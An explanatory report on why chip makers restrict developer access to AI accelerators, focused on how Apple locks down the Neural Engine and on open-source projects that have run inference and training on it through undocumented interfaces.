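# Why chip makers restrict developer access to AI accelerators, and what the restrictions do to research and competition

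## What an accelerator stack is and what it means to close one

An AI accelerator is a processor built mainly for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. In this report, the term includes graphics processors (GPUs) used for that work. Companies train and run chatbots on large accelerators in data centres. Phones and laptops contain a smaller, low-power kind called a neural processing unit (NPU), which shares a chip with the general-purpose processor (CPU) and the GPU. Apple's NPU, the Apple Neural Engine, has been in the company's phone chips since 2017 and its Mac chips since 2020.

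An accelerator stack consists of the hardware and the layers of software between it and a program: a framework, a compiler, a runtime, a driver and firmware. The chip maker usually writes most of these layers, so it decides how far down the stack outside developers can work. A closed stack has layers that outsiders may not read about, program or replace. Almost every stack has at least one such layer, so the word "closed" means little unless the writer specifies which layers are closed.

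The Neural Engine is both very common and very poorly documented. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), in which Bryngelson, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, measured the chip and decompiled Apple's software, turning machine code back into something a person can read. Apple (2026) announced in January that it had more than 2.5 billion active devices, and its chief executive, John Ternus, confirmed on 2 November that the total was still above that mark, according to AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion active devices gives Apple Services a massive audience* (2026). The number of Neural Engines must be lower, because Apple's total includes watches and TV boxes, as MacRumors' *Apple Now Has Over 1 Billion Active iPhones Worldwide* (2021) explained, and presumably still some Macs with Intel processors. But iPhones alone had passed a billion by 2021,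 and nearly every iPhone and iPad in use today has the engine.

### The arithmetic, and why a special chip does it cheaply

A neural network stores what it has learned in weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. Training finds these weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error, works out how each weight contributed to it, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats. Inference is using the finished network on new input. Makers design NPUs for inference, while data-centre accelerators do both.

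In either case the main operation is matrix multiplication. Each entry of the result is the sum of the products of matching elements in a row of the first matrix and a column of the second. Multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices takes about 1.07 billion multiplications and as many additions, or about 2.1 billion operations.

The numbers come in several formats. An fp16 number is a 16-bit floating-point number with about three significant decimal digits and a maximum magnitude of 65,504. An int8 number is a whole number from −128 to 127 that fits in 8 bits. To store a weight *w* as int8, software keeps a whole number *q* and a shared scale factor *s*, and recovers the weight as *w* = *s* × *q*. With a scale of 0.02, a stored 50 represents a weight of 1.0. Int8 weights take half the memory of fp16 weights but are less precise. Bryngelson measured a relative error of about 1 percent with int8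 weights, compared with about 0.02 percent with fp16.

Vendors state speed in TFLOPS, trillions of floating-point operations per second, or in TOPS, trillions of operations per second of a type the vendor chooses, usually int8 for NPUs. Many chips do int8 arithmetic at twice the rate of fp16, so the two figures are not interchangeable. Both are maximum speeds that a given job may not reach. The Neural Engine in Apple's M1 chip reaches about 12 TFLOPS in fp16, so the multiplication above should take 0.18 milliseconds, but sending the engine any job takes at least 0.23 milliseconds. The engine falls much further below its peak when it multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers, which is most of what a language model does when it writes text one word at a time. Each two-byte weight is then used in one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte fetched. The M1's engine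 can fetch about 85 billion bytes a second, so it manages about 85 billion operations a second, less than one percent of its peak. On Bryngelson's figures, a job needs about 141 operations per byte before its speed is limited by arithmetic rather than by fetching data.

The main reason not to do all this on the CPU is energy. A CPU fetches and decodes instructions for every small step. For a sum of products it also has to track its place in the loop, which *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives as its example of effort only loosely related to the task. An accelerator does a great many multiplications per instruction, so it spends less energy on instructions for each one. Moving less data may save even more. Fetching the inputs of a single multiply-and-add can take ten to a hundred times the energy of the arithmetic, according to *21st Century Computer Architecture* (2016). In the example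 above, each number is used in 1,024 multiplications, so a chip that holds it close to the multipliers avoids most of those fetches. *Democratizing Domain-Specific Computing* (2022) also lists narrow number formats, massive parallelism and designing the algorithm and circuit together as sources of savings.

The advantage holds even over a GPU, which is already a parallel machine. On one image-processing operation (a 3×3 convolution with 256 channels), the Neural Engine ran 3.8 times faster than the GPU on the same chip and was 9 times more energy-efficient. The designer gives up generality in exchange. Some operations do not run on the engine at all, including three-dimensional convolution, even though the engine's hardware tables list it as supported.

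### One multiplication, from Python to the chip

Suppose a developer writes a model in PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building neural networks, and one line multiplies an input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. On an Apple device, that line passes through the following layers.

The developer first converts the model into a file for one of Apple's public frameworks. The newer framework, described in Apple's *Core AI*, uses an .aimodel file. Bryngelson traced the lower layers starting from the older one, Core ML. The steps after conversion don't use Python. The framework receives a graph, which lists operations such as "multiply *x* by *W*" with the sizes of their inputs and the weights they use. Apple's software assigns each part of the graph to the CPU, the GPU or the Neural Engine.

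The compiler receives the part meant for the engine. It checks the multiplication against the chip's limits (on the M1, no side of a matrix may exceed 16,384), replaces it with the engine's own operation, and arranges the weights in the order the hardware will read them. It then outputs a program in a format specific to the engine. Compilation is slow, so the system compiles once and saves the result to disk.

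The runtime takes that program and the actual values of *x*. It loads the program, attaches a block of memory to each named input and output, and puts the job in a queue. Apple adds a daemon here, a background process that is the only one allowed to open the device. The daemon loads the program for the application, which can then submit each run directly to the driver.

The driver is part of the kernel, the operating system's privileged core. When it receives a request that names a loaded program and some memory, it turns the request into a command and places it in a mailbox, a small channel between the CPU and the accelerator. Firmware, the software that runs on the accelerator, then reads the command. On Apple's accelerator, the firmware is a small real-time operating system that starts the data transfers and controls the power.

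Finally, the chip reads *x* and *W* as fp16, multiplies them, adds up the products in a wider format, and rounds to fp16 only at the end. The wider format matters because a running total kept in fp16 stops growing at about 2,000 if you keep adding ones to it. At that point, the gaps between neighbouring fp16 numbers are larger than one. The chip writes the result to the block of memory that the runtime set aside, and the application reads it there.

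### Five levels of access

A developer could in principle program at any layer of this chain. A five-level scale can describe how far down a vendor lets outsiders program.

1. Only the vendor's own models run on the accelerator. Core AI was at this level until June 2026. It already ran Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features built into Apple's systems, and InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple was now making it available to outside developers.
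2. Outsiders hand over a model, and the vendor's software decides where it runs. This is where Core AI stands today. A developer can express a preference for the Neural Engine "but it's up to Core AI", as Apple staff answered in the forum thread *Is Core AI capable of submitting Neural Engine requests in the background?*
3. Outsiders choose the processor and can confirm that the work ran there. With Intel's OpenVINO toolkit, for instance, a program can name the NPU as its target and afterwards query which device is executing the model.
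4. Outsiders write their own compute kernels, small programs that run on the accelerator, in a documented language. Nvidia's CUDA is the best-known case. Apple offers the same for its GPU, through a language called Metal.
5. The vendor documents the machine instructions, and outsiders can replace the compiler and the driver. AMD's NPU under Linux is an example, with a reservation that comes up below.

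The step from level 2 to level 3 determines whether a measurement is meaningful, because someone who times a model without knowing which processor ran it learns little about any of the processors. In the thread *Compute unit specification for function runs*, a developer reported that models meant for the Neural Engine sometimes ran on the GPU, and asked for a supported way to check. An Apple engineer replied that a profiling tool shows which processors a model uses, though not for each operation, and that a running program has no way to find out.

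A level applies to one processor and one way of accessing it, so a single company can have several levels. Core AI accepts custom Metal compute kernels, as an Apple engineer noted in *Core ML RIP?*, which puts the GPU at level 4. The Neural Engine, on the same chip and in the same framework, is at level 2. The levels describe what a vendor supports, which can be much less than what is possible. Bryngelson reached the Neural Engine's runtime from an ordinary program, with no special permission, by calling private interfaces. These are functions that Apple's own software uses but that Apple does not document or support for anyone else.

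### What keeps outsiders out

The mildest obstacle is missing documentation. Apple doesn't publish the Neural Engine's instruction set (the list of machine instructions the chip executes) or a description of its driver. A determined person can still work these out, and several have, but the work takes months and an operating system update can undo it.

A technical lock is firmer because the machine enforces it. Many chips load only firmware that carries the maker's digital signature, a code that can be produced only with the maker's secret key. Apple also uses entitlements, signed permissions that let a program use a protected function. The Neural Engine's driver opens the device only to programs with a particular entitlement, and Bryngelson found exactly two on the whole system, the daemon and a closely related program. Mac owners can switch off some protections. In *One model, two accelerators*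 (2026), the open-source project ANEMLL describes running one language model on the Neural Engine and the GPU together. It warns that its research build works only with Apple's system integrity protection turned off, a step few people would take to use an app.

Contracts and store rules restrict how software is distributed without changing what the hardware can run. Bryngelson's direct route runs on a developer's own Mac, but it is not "App-Store-safe" because Apple's store rules bar apps that call private interfaces. That may hardly matter to a researcher, but it is close to decisive for a company that wants to sell an iPhone app, however good the reverse engineering is.

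A maker can also close its stack by not selling the hardware. Google built its Tensor Processing Unit, a data-centre accelerator, for its own use, and for years outsiders could only rent time on one in Google's cloud. Customers can write programs for a rented chip, and may get good documentation, but they cannot open it up, replace its firmware or put it in a competing data centre.

These obstacles need different remedies. A signature check would still block developers who had a published manual, and changing store rules would still leave the instructions undocumented.

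### Open at one layer, closed at the next

AMD's NPU shows that a single stack can mix open and closed parts. *AMD NPU* (Santan, 2024), a page that AMD contributed to the Linux kernel documentation, describes the path of a job in eleven steps. The compiler produces two files, one to configure the chip's grid of small processors and one with the commands that direct them. The driver reserves some columns of the grid, the firmware creates a protected context for the job, and the program copies its commands into memory and submits them. The driver then notifies the firmware through a mailbox, the firmware executes the commands, and an interrupt signals that the job is finished. The sequence is much the same as Apple's, but nobody had to decompile software to learn it. Two compilers, the runtime and the driver are open source, so anyone may change them.

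When the driver starts the NPU, it uses a separate security processor on the chip to load firmware that AMD has signed. An outsider can rewrite every layer above the firmware but still depends on AMD for the firmware itself. *ZimaOS on AMD Ryzen AI MAX+ 395 NPU*, a guide from the home-server maker ZimaSpace, describes a machine on which the open driver loads correctly but the NPU never appears because the firmware file is missing.

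Apple publicly documents the frameworks at the top of its accelerator stack but nothing beneath them. The firmware at the bottom is unencrypted, however, so outsiders can still read it.

The first question is whether vendors close layers for engineering or strategic reasons. A vendor might keep a layer closed because the hardware changes with every generation, because programs sharing a device must be kept apart, or because it wants to retain customers and exclude rivals. AMD's published compilers and driver show that an NPU can work with those layers open, which counts against any claim that closing them is unavoidable. But AMD still locked its firmware, so even a fairly open vendor may see good reason to control part of the stack. The second question is which experiments closure prevents or makes unreliable, and which products and rival chips it keeps off the market. This question needs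 separate evidence, because the harm a lock does to outsiders can't be inferred from the vendor's reason for it.

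## How Apple controls access to the Neural Engine

Outside developers have two supported ways to use the Neural Engine, Core ML, which dates from 2017, and Core AI, which Apple introduced in June 2026. With both, the developer supplies a finished model and Apple's software runs it. That June, a developer asked on Apple's forum whether the company had, or planned, a language for programming the engine like the one it provides for the GPU. Apple's support engineer replied that there was "no public API or language for programming the ANE directly", and added that anyone who needed one could file a request. (An API is a set of functions that outside programs may call, and ANE stands for Apple Neural Engine.)

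Core ML is the easier of the two to examine because Bryngelson's account of the lower layers starts from it. That account is based mostly on an M1 Mac, so some details probably differ on newer chips and systems.

### Asking for the engine

An app loads its model with a setting that limits which processors Core ML may use. Apple's *MLComputeUnits* lists four options: all processors, the CPU alone, the CPU and GPU, or the CPU and Neural Engine. Every option includes the CPU, so a developer can exclude other processors but can't restrict a model to the Neural Engine. If the developer picks "CPU and Neural Engine", the GPU should get no work, but Core ML can still run the entire model on the CPU.

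Core ML's planner then picks a processor for each operation by solving a shortest-path problem, according to *Software stack*, a chapter in the online edition of Bryngelson's guide. Each point on a path pairs one operation with one processor that can run it, and the planner looks for the path from the first operation to the last with the lowest total. Several hundred decision trees, which Apple fitted in advance, estimate the time for each point. The planner adds a fixed penalty to the total each time it starts a new stretch of work on a processor. It adds another whenever data moves between processors, because the Neural Engine lays out numbers in memory differently and the system has to rearrange them.

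These overheads can push a model off the engine altogether. In an example with invented numbers, a model has three operations. The first and third each take 1 millisecond on the engine and 2 on the GPU. The second can run only on the GPU, where it takes 1 millisecond. Each start adds 0.5 milliseconds, and each move between the engine and the GPU adds 1. Splitting the model takes 3 milliseconds for computing, 1.5 for three starts and 2 for two moves, or 6.5 in total. Running everything on the GPU takes 5 milliseconds for computing and 0.5 for one start, or 5.5 in total. The planner therefore uses the GPU throughout, even though the engine is twice as fast at two of the three operations. If the developer replaces only the second operation with one that the engine can run in 1 millisecond, the whole model moves to the engine, where it takes 3.5 milliseconds.

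A developer who suspects this can call MLComputePlan, a public function that reports which processors could run each operation, which one the planner prefers, and why an operation doesn't qualify for a given processor. The report helps a lot in redesigning a model, but it is a forecast made without running anything. When the app runs the model, it gets back the output but, as Bryngelson found, no record of which processor produced it.

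Apple's profiling tool helps only on a developer's own device. If a model slows down on a customer's phone after a system update, the developer has to guess whether the phone now runs it on another processor.

### From the runtime to the firmware

Espresso, the private runtime below the planner, manages compilation for the engine and handles the parts of the model that go to the CPU and GPU. Core ML exposes little of this to developers, who mostly notice a delay the first time a model loads. *Making Apple Neural Engine work in a custom inference stack*, from the image-generation app Draw Things, reports that the delay can be 20 to 50 seconds.

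Apple's background services compile the model outside the app's own process. The app sends them the model in an intermediate language, a form between source code and machine instructions. The central service, a daemon called aned, opens the engine for every app and signs each compiled program before loading it.

The same daemon, aned, also divides the engine's time among apps. An M1 has only one Neural Engine, so jobs from different apps go through a single queue, and aned can reduce the number of jobs an app has waiting when other apps need the engine. Developers can't see the queue through Core ML, so it is hard to tell whether a delay comes from a busy engine or a slow model.

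Once aned has loaded the program, each run takes the same path through the driver and firmware as the matrix multiplication in the earlier example. The developer makes one function call, which covers that whole path and returns a prediction.

### The locks

Apple enforces this route with two checks in the driver and a rule for apps.

The system first checks whether a program has the entitlement to open the engine, com.apple.ane.iokit-user-access, which only aned and its per-user version have. Developers can't add it to their own programs, because the system doesn't accept it under an ordinary developer's signature.

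*Kernel driver and IOKit ABI*, another chapter of the guide, also lists lesser entitlements that Apple gives some of its own software. Five system programs can load small sets of extra weights, called adapters, onto a large model already in memory, so that one model can do several jobs. Four can share a loaded model between processes. One can use a compiler service with a longer time allowance, meant for large models. These entitlements give Apple's features an advantage over a rival app on the same phone by saving memory and waiting time, but they don't make the engine's arithmetic any faster.

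The signature check probably matters more than the entitlement. Before a program reaches the firmware, the driver verifies a cryptographic signature over its contents and checks that the system trusts the file it came from. Only programs that aned compiled and signed on that machine pass, according to the chapter *Entitlement boundary*. A program written by hand or built with a different compiler fails to load.

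Apple's compiler therefore determines what everyone else can run on the engine. Even if a researcher worked out the complete instruction set and wrote a better compiler, macOS would not load its output, and the researcher could only write better input for Apple's compiler. Bryngelson's direct route has the same limit, because it skips Core ML's planner but still needs aned to compile and sign. If Apple's compiler has no translation for an operation, outsiders can't add one. For example, the hardware tables list three-dimensional convolution, and the compiler recognises it but can't turn it into a program for the engine. Because outsiders can't load their own programs, they can't easily find out whether the hardware is incapable of the operation or Apple never wrote the code.

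Apple's access restrictions don't explain every missing feature. *Entitlement boundary* covers four features that don't work on the direct route, and none of them runs on the M1's engine through Core ML either. For instance, the M1 lacks the circuitry to update a model's stored data in place, so an entitlement wouldn't enable that feature. Core ML accepts numbers in the bf16 format but converts them to fp16 before the engine receives them. Signing may also serve a security purpose, since it keeps malformed programs away from the firmware.

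Neither check stops an ordinary program from calling Apple's private interfaces and letting aned do the signing, but Apple's *App Review Guidelines* prohibit apps from doing so. Guideline 2.5.1 begins "Apps may only use public APIs". Apple marks it as applying to both App Store review and notarization, the review for iPhone apps distributed outside the App Store, so a company can't avoid the rule by using a rival store where Apple permits one. Guideline 2.4.4, marked the same way, bars developers from encouraging users to disable security features. A product like ANEMLL's research build, which needs system integrity protection turned off, would probably violate that guideline as well. Apple restricts Mac software less, because developers can offer it on their own websites without going through App Review.

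### What a developer can do within the rules

Draw Things tried both Apple's supported interfaces and its private ones. Its engineers got a convolution running at peak speed through the private interfaces but then abandoned them. The compiled program had fixed weights, while the app needed to supply weights as it ran, and Draw Things did not think this design justified the risk of relying on an unsupported interface.

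The Draw Things engineers went back to Core ML but used it only for matrix multiplications, whereas developers usually give it a whole model. The app's own software runs everything else and calls Core ML each time it needs a multiplication. This gives the app control of memory and scheduling, and presumably leaves few decisions to Core ML's planner. The engineers measured about 22 trillion operations a second, against an advertised 38 trillion. The version they released in April 2026 generates images up to 1.8 times faster on an M4.

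That is a good result for a level 2 interface, and it counts against the view that only direct access makes the engine useful. But the design wasn't practical until Apple changed Core ML. Core ML runs the work in a separate process, so the app has to send it data for every multiplication. Before the 26 releases of Apple's systems, Core ML often couldn't accept int8 numbers directly, and the app would have had to expand them to fp16 or 32-bit integers first, doubling or quadrupling the data. The M3 and M4 were already on sale when Apple removed this limit, so owners of those chips got the speed-up from a change in Apple's interface.

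### What Core AI adds

Apple released Core AI to the public with version 27 of its operating systems. macOS 27 shipped on 14 September 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *macOS 27 Golden Gate*. InfoQ called Core AI the official successor to Core ML, but an Apple engineer wrote in *Core ML RIP?* that Core ML remains supported. Apple recommends Core AI for generative models, while Core ML still runs older kinds of model that Core AI can't, such as decision trees.

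Much of the new control is over memory and repeated runs. In Apple's *Meet Core AI* (2026), an engineer builds a game of snake in which a small neural network chooses each move. At first the game slows down as it goes on, because the network reprocesses the entire history at every step. The engineer then stores the earlier intermediate results in a "state", a block of memory that the model can read and update in place, and the game keeps a steady speed. A chatbot needs the same technique to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new word. Developers can also allocate memory for the outputs in advance, choose the most efficient layout for the inputs, and overlap several runs.

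Core AI also gives developers some control over when compilation happens. The file that ships with an app works on any Apple device, but each device has to "specialize" it before use. Specialization divides up and optimises the model, then produces executable code for each processor involved. That code works only on the kind of device and the system version that produced it. Developers can trigger specialization early, for example straight after a download, or do part of the compiling on their own computers, but the last step always happens on the customer's device. This would be expected if aned still has to sign every program for the engine.

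After a system update, the device has to specialize the model again. An Apple engineer confirmed in *Specialized models across OS updates* that this requires the original file, so an app that deleted the file to save space must download it again. For a large language model, that could mean many gigabytes.

Core AI gives developers less control than Core ML over where a model runs. They can set the Neural Engine as the preferred processor, but the GPU and CPU stay available. They can restrict a model only to the CPU. Core ML has an option to exclude the GPU while keeping the engine, but Core AI had no equivalent when an Apple engineer answered a developer's questions in *Compute unit specification for function runs*, writing that "there is no way to request only neural engine". With the preference set, Core AI is supposed to use the engine for every operation that can run there. The developer's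 work ran on the GPU instead, perhaps because the engine didn't support some operation or because the scheduler wasn't working correctly.

The engineer said that some operations can't run on some processors, so keeping the others available ensures that a model works on every device. That is a sensible default, and most app developers would probably choose it. But it doesn't explain why Apple offers no strict option, under which a model would return an error if any part of it couldn't run on the engine. A researcher measuring the engine would much prefer the error, and so might the developer of an app that works in the background, where iOS restricts use of the GPU.

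These answers date from June and describe the first test version of the software. Apple could have changed things before release, but there is little sign that it did. Apple's *Updates* (2026), a list of what is new for developers in the 27 releases, describes Core AI and several other AI frameworks but no language for the Neural Engine. In late November, the index of Apple's *Core AI Q&A* (2026) still showed only one reply, from June, to the question about choosing processors.

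### The GPU on the same chip

Developers can add their own compute kernels to a Core AI model, but these run on the GPU. A model that otherwise runs on the Neural Engine therefore has to move its data to the GPU for the kernel's operation and back afterwards. Apple's *Custom Metal Kernels* explains how to write the kernels. The developer writes the core of the operation in Metal. For adding two lists of numbers, this is one line that adds a single pair. The developer also sets how many copies of that code run in parallel and supplies an ordinary PyTorch version, from which the converter works out the size of the result. The kernel then becomes one operation within the model. Apple still labels the functions for writing kernels experimental.

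Each GPU core in Apple's M5 and A19 chips now contains a unit for matrix arithmetic, which Apple calls a neural accelerator. Despite the name, these units are separate from the Neural Engine. They do similar work, and developers can program them. Apple's *Optimize custom machine learning operations with Metal tensors* (2026) demonstrates this with attention, the step in which a language model computes how the words in a text relate to one another. Attention multiplies two matrices, rescales each row of the result, and multiplies by a third matrix. A well-known method called FlashAttention combines these steps in one compute kernel, which avoids writing the large intermediate matrix to memory. In the demonstration, an Apple engineer writes a version in Metal and adds it to an image-recognition model that runs under Core AI.

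The Neural Engine can run combined attention too, because Apple's compiler includes it. A researcher who invents a new form of attention can write it for the GPU the same day, but to run it on the Neural Engine, they have to build it from operations that Apple's compiler already accepts and hope the compiler combines them well.

Developers use the GPU's matrix units through a library named TensorOps, which uses other circuits on chips that lack the units. Apple can therefore redesign the units and update the library, and existing compute kernels should keep working. The Neural Engine is less flexible than a GPU. It follows a fixed graph of operations, and a program can't branch according to the numbers it encounters. A similar arrangement for the engine would therefore need a language that describes graphs of operations rather than the behaviour of thousands of parallel threads. Apple's compiler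 already accepts an intermediate language of roughly that kind, but outside developers have no documentation for using it on the engine and no supported way to send the compiled program there.

On the five-level scale, Apple's processors come out as follows.

| Processor | Supported route | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Any compiler | 5 | Arm publishes the instruction set, and developers can use compilers from other makers; no separate driver is involved |
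| GPU, including the M5's matrix units | Metal | 4 | Developers write compute kernels in a documented language, but Apple's compiler and driver translate and run them |
| Neural Engine | Core ML | 2 | Developers can exclude the GPU and read a forecast of the plan, but can't require the engine or confirm its use at run time |
| Neural Engine | Core AI | 2 | Developers can state a preference, but only the restriction to the CPU is binding |

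The low rating matters less to app developers when the GPU is a strong alternative, as it is on recent chips. Draw Things found that the GPU on an M5 generates images slightly faster than the Neural Engine, and it offers the engine on that chip as a way to save energy. A Mac on mains power doesn't need that saving, but on a phone it may determine whether a feature can run for long.

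## What direct access to the Neural Engine has shown

Five projects have used the Neural Engine without going through Core ML, and three of them have trained neural networks on it. Core ML can fine-tune a model on a device, but Bryngelson found that only the forward pass may run on the engine, while the GPU or CPU computes the weight updates. The projects also provide the best evidence on why the engine lacks particular features. Apple may withhold a feature in software, may never have written the code for it, or may have left the circuitry out of the chip. A software update could add the feature in either of the first two cases.

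### Five routes beneath Core ML

Developers of the open-source framework tinygrad were the first to access the engine directly. *ANEForge* (Bryngelson, 2026) describes how they ran single operations on it from macOS in 2020 and 2021. They took programs that Apple's compiler had already produced and submitted them to the driver through a low-level interface. The driver checks for an entitlement, so they patched the part of macOS that verifies entitlements and gave the permission to their own copy of Python. They didn't run a complete model, and few people would weaken their Mac's security this way, but their work showed that the restriction was a check in the operating system.

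Work connected with Asahi Linux, a project to run Linux on Apple's computers, avoids that check by replacing the operating system. A developer named Yoon wrote an open driver and library for the engine. Apple's entitlement and signature checks depend on Apple's driver, so presumably neither applies under Linux. A model still has to be compiled on a Mac first, because Yoon's tool converts the output of Apple's compiler. If the signature check doesn't apply, the obstacle to writing a replacement compiler for Linux is more likely the work of figuring out an undocumented program format that differs between chips.

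Three projects from 2026 returned to macOS and apparently needed no changes to it. Manjeet Singh's *ANE Training*, which began as a "weekend research hack", uses the private interfaces through which Apple's own software passes models to aned. Singh's code writes a model in Apple's intermediate language, aned compiles and signs it, and the code then runs the result. In March, *Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) used the same interfaces and added a compiler that simplifies a model and checks it against the engine's known limits. ANEForge, Bryngelson's Python package, followed in June and works one layer higher, at the Espresso runtime that Core ML uses.

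The later projects needed fewer permissions because they left more of the work to Apple's software. The tinygrad developers had to open the device themselves, whereas the 2026 projects left all the preparation to aned, Apple's background service for the Neural Engine. All five projects still depend on Apple's compiler.

With ANEForge, unlike Core ML, developers can be certain where a model runs. It compiles the model into a program that runs only on the Neural Engine, and compilation fails if the engine can't run an operation. Core AI doesn't give researchers this strict option. Bryngelson used ANEForge to run an image classifier (ResNet-18), a vision transformer and a sentence encoder, and the outputs were almost identical to those of the standard frameworks.

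Direct access doesn't guarantee speed. On an M4 Max, Kumaresan ran GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, at 170 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on the engine and 283 on the CPU. Both processors produced the same 64-token continuation of a test prompt. The engine was slower because each token required many small jobs, and every job has a fixed overhead.

### Why fixed weights make training awkward

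Compiled programs for the engine have fixed weights, which is one reason Draw Things gave up on the private interfaces. Fixed weights make sense for inference, because the weights never change and the device can compile the model once. Training changes every weight at every step, so a compiled program is out of date after one step.

Kumaresan's first version recompiled the model's 60 programs containing weights at every training step. At about 70 milliseconds each, this took 4,200 milliseconds per step, compared with 908 for the training computation itself. Apple's compiler also stops working after about 119 compilations in one process, and each step needed 72, including some for programs without weights. The software therefore had to save its progress and restart after every step.

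The second version avoids the compiler by unloading each program, replacing its weight files, and loading it again. This cut the time for a weight update from 4,200 to 494 milliseconds, and for the whole step from 5,108 to 1,345 milliseconds. A run of 1,000 steps took 22 minutes instead of about 85.

Singh instead treats the weights as inputs. Matrix multiplication is mathematically the same whether the weights are constants or arrive with the data. Singh's software packs the weights and the data into one block of memory, and the compiled program slices them apart. The program doesn't need recompiling when the weights change, but the compiler can no longer arrange them in advance. Convolutions are harder to handle this way because the engine's own convolution requires fixed weights, so Bryngelson had to build a trainable convolution for ANEForge out of simpler operations.

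Singh packed everything into one block because requests with several inputs failed with an error. Kumaresan ran into the same error and traced it to a rule that all inputs must occupy the same amount of memory. They must also be in alphabetical order by name, or the engine reads the wrong data without reporting a problem. Singh could have learned this from a single page of documentation. Kumaresan lists 20 such rules and limits, 14 of them discovered through failed compilations, errors and corrupted results.

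Kumaresan also supplied adapters as inputs. Adapters are extra weights that a few of Apple's own programs have an entitlement to load. An adapted layer calculates *Y* = *XW* + α(*XA*)*B*, where *W* is the original table of weights, *A* and *B* are two thin tables, and α sets the strength of the adapter. If *W* is 768 by 768 and the thin side of *A* and *B* is 8, the adapter has 12,288 numbers, about 2 percent of the 589,824 in *W*. The original weights stay in the compiled program, and an app can switch adapters by supplying different inputs. This shows that an outsider can get part of what the entitlement gives without having it, though Kumaresan hasn't yet connected the method to a complete language model.

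### A backward pass made of forward operations

The engine has no operations designed for training. Apple's compiler includes operations for calculating gradients, which measure how the error would change if each number in the network changed slightly, but these run on the GPU. The three projects worked around this because most gradients can be calculated with ordinary arithmetic.

The backward pass works through the network from the last layer to the first, calculating gradients. For the multiplication *Y* = *XW*, the later layers supply *G*, the gradient for every entry of *Y*. The gradient for the input is *G* multiplied by the transpose of *W* (*W* with its rows and columns swapped), and this goes back to the previous layer. The gradient for the weights is the transpose of *X* multiplied by *G*. Both are matrix multiplications, which the engine does well.

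After that, an optimiser uses the gradients to change the weights. All three projects use Adam, a standard method that stores two running averages for each weight. With *g* for the gradient, it calculates

*M* ← β₁*M* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*V* ← β₂*V* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

*W* ← *W* − η*M* / (√*V* + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients lose weight in the averages, η sets the step size, and ε prevents division by zero. These formulas need only addition, multiplication, division and square roots, all of which the engine supports.

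Singh and Kumaresan's software runs the forward pass on the engine, along with the part of the backward pass that carries gradients from layer to layer. The CPU calculates the gradients for the weights and runs the Adam optimizer. Bryngelson's ANEForge does this work on the engine too. It uses the same block of memory for an output of one run and an input of the next, so the weights and Adam's averages stay in place between steps. The CPU only has to send new examples and the step size.

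### How well the training worked

Singh trained two models on an M4, one with 109 million weights and one with 596 million. A training step took 91 milliseconds for the smaller model and 412 for the larger. These times are respectable for an unsupported weekend project, but the engine ran at only about 5–9 percent of its peak. Singh attributes this low utilization to unsolved engineering problems, notes that the CPU still handles many operations, and says the method doesn't replace GPU training for anything beyond small research models. The step times don't measure how good the models became.

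Kumaresan's run provides more evidence about learning, though the results are mixed. Kumaresan trained a model of nearly the same size, with 110 million weights, on simple children's stories. An earlier project, ANEgpt, had failed on the second step after resuming from saved weights, when its calculations began producing invalid numbers. Kumaresan traced this to three bugs: the software compiled its programs before loading the saved weights, some values exceeded the fp16 maximum, and some weight files contained garbage. With these fixed, Kumaresan's model trained for 1,000 steps without producing an invalid number.

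The error fell from 12.3 to 6.2 with the slow method, which recompiled at every step, but only to 8.9 or 9.6 with the fast one (the paper gives both figures). A model that gave all 32,000 tokens an equal chance would score about 10.4 (the natural logarithm of 32,000), so after 1,000 fast steps the model was only slightly better than guessing. Kumaresan attributes the gap between the two methods to the order of the training examples. The gap seems large for that explanation, which leaves some doubt about whether the fast method updates the model equally well. Kumaresan claims only that the process is "mechanically stable", which the evidence supports.

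Bryngelson's test is the most convincing of the three because it includes a matched comparison. ANEForge trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with the forward pass, backward pass and optimiser all on the engine. The network classified 71.2 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 72.9 percent for a PyTorch model with the same arrangement of layers. The engine's lower precision or chance might explain the gap, but the engine clearly learned the task. In a separate test on handwritten digits, Bryngelson trained the same network on an M1 and an M5. After 300 steps, the two runs scored 90.8 and 90.7 percent.

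Bryngelson found that training networks of this size was no faster on the engine than on the CPU or GPU, because the fixed time needed to send each job exceeds the time spent on arithmetic.

Limited precision caused problems in all three projects. The smallest positive number in fp16 is about 0.00000006, and gradients are often smaller, so they become zero. The usual remedy is to multiply the error by a large number before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient. Singh multiplies by 256 times the number of layers, or 3,072 for the smaller model. The Adam optimizer largely cancels this factor, because it divides an average of the gradients by the square root of an average of their squares.

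Multiplying by too much can make values overflow instead. On the M1 and M2, some operations that cut a piece out of a table multiply its values by 16 internally, so anything much above 4,094 exceeds the fp16 maximum and becomes infinite. Bryngelson's gradients for one convolution were correct with a factor of 384, but one of them became infinite with a factor of 512. The M5 doesn't have this problem.

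### What the engine accepts

Bryngelson tried all 166 operations in Apple's intermediate language, and 116 compiled and ran on the engine. ANEForge offers 100 of these. It also offers 19 operations that Apple's public tools never produce, which it reaches by describing a layer to the compiler in a lower-level format.

The October edition of Bryngelson's guide has a different count because its longer list includes some of the compiler's internal operations. Of the 187 operations listed, about 108 run natively on an M1, and Apple's compiler rejects 37 for every chip from the M1 to the M5. The rejected operations include multiplying all the numbers in a list together and writing values to scattered positions in a table. Developers can rewrite some of these. For example, they can multiply a list of positive numbers by adding their logarithms and taking the exponential of the total.

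An operation can fail even when the hardware supports it. Language models need a mask in their attention step to stop each word from drawing on the words after it. Singh reported that the engine's hardware ignores the mask, and had the CPU apply it instead. But the engine has a built-in attention layer that accepts a mask, and Bryngelson got that layer working through ANEForge. The compiler contains the layer but never uses it for models from Apple's public tools. It splits attention into separate operations instead, and the mask seems to get lost somewhere along that route.

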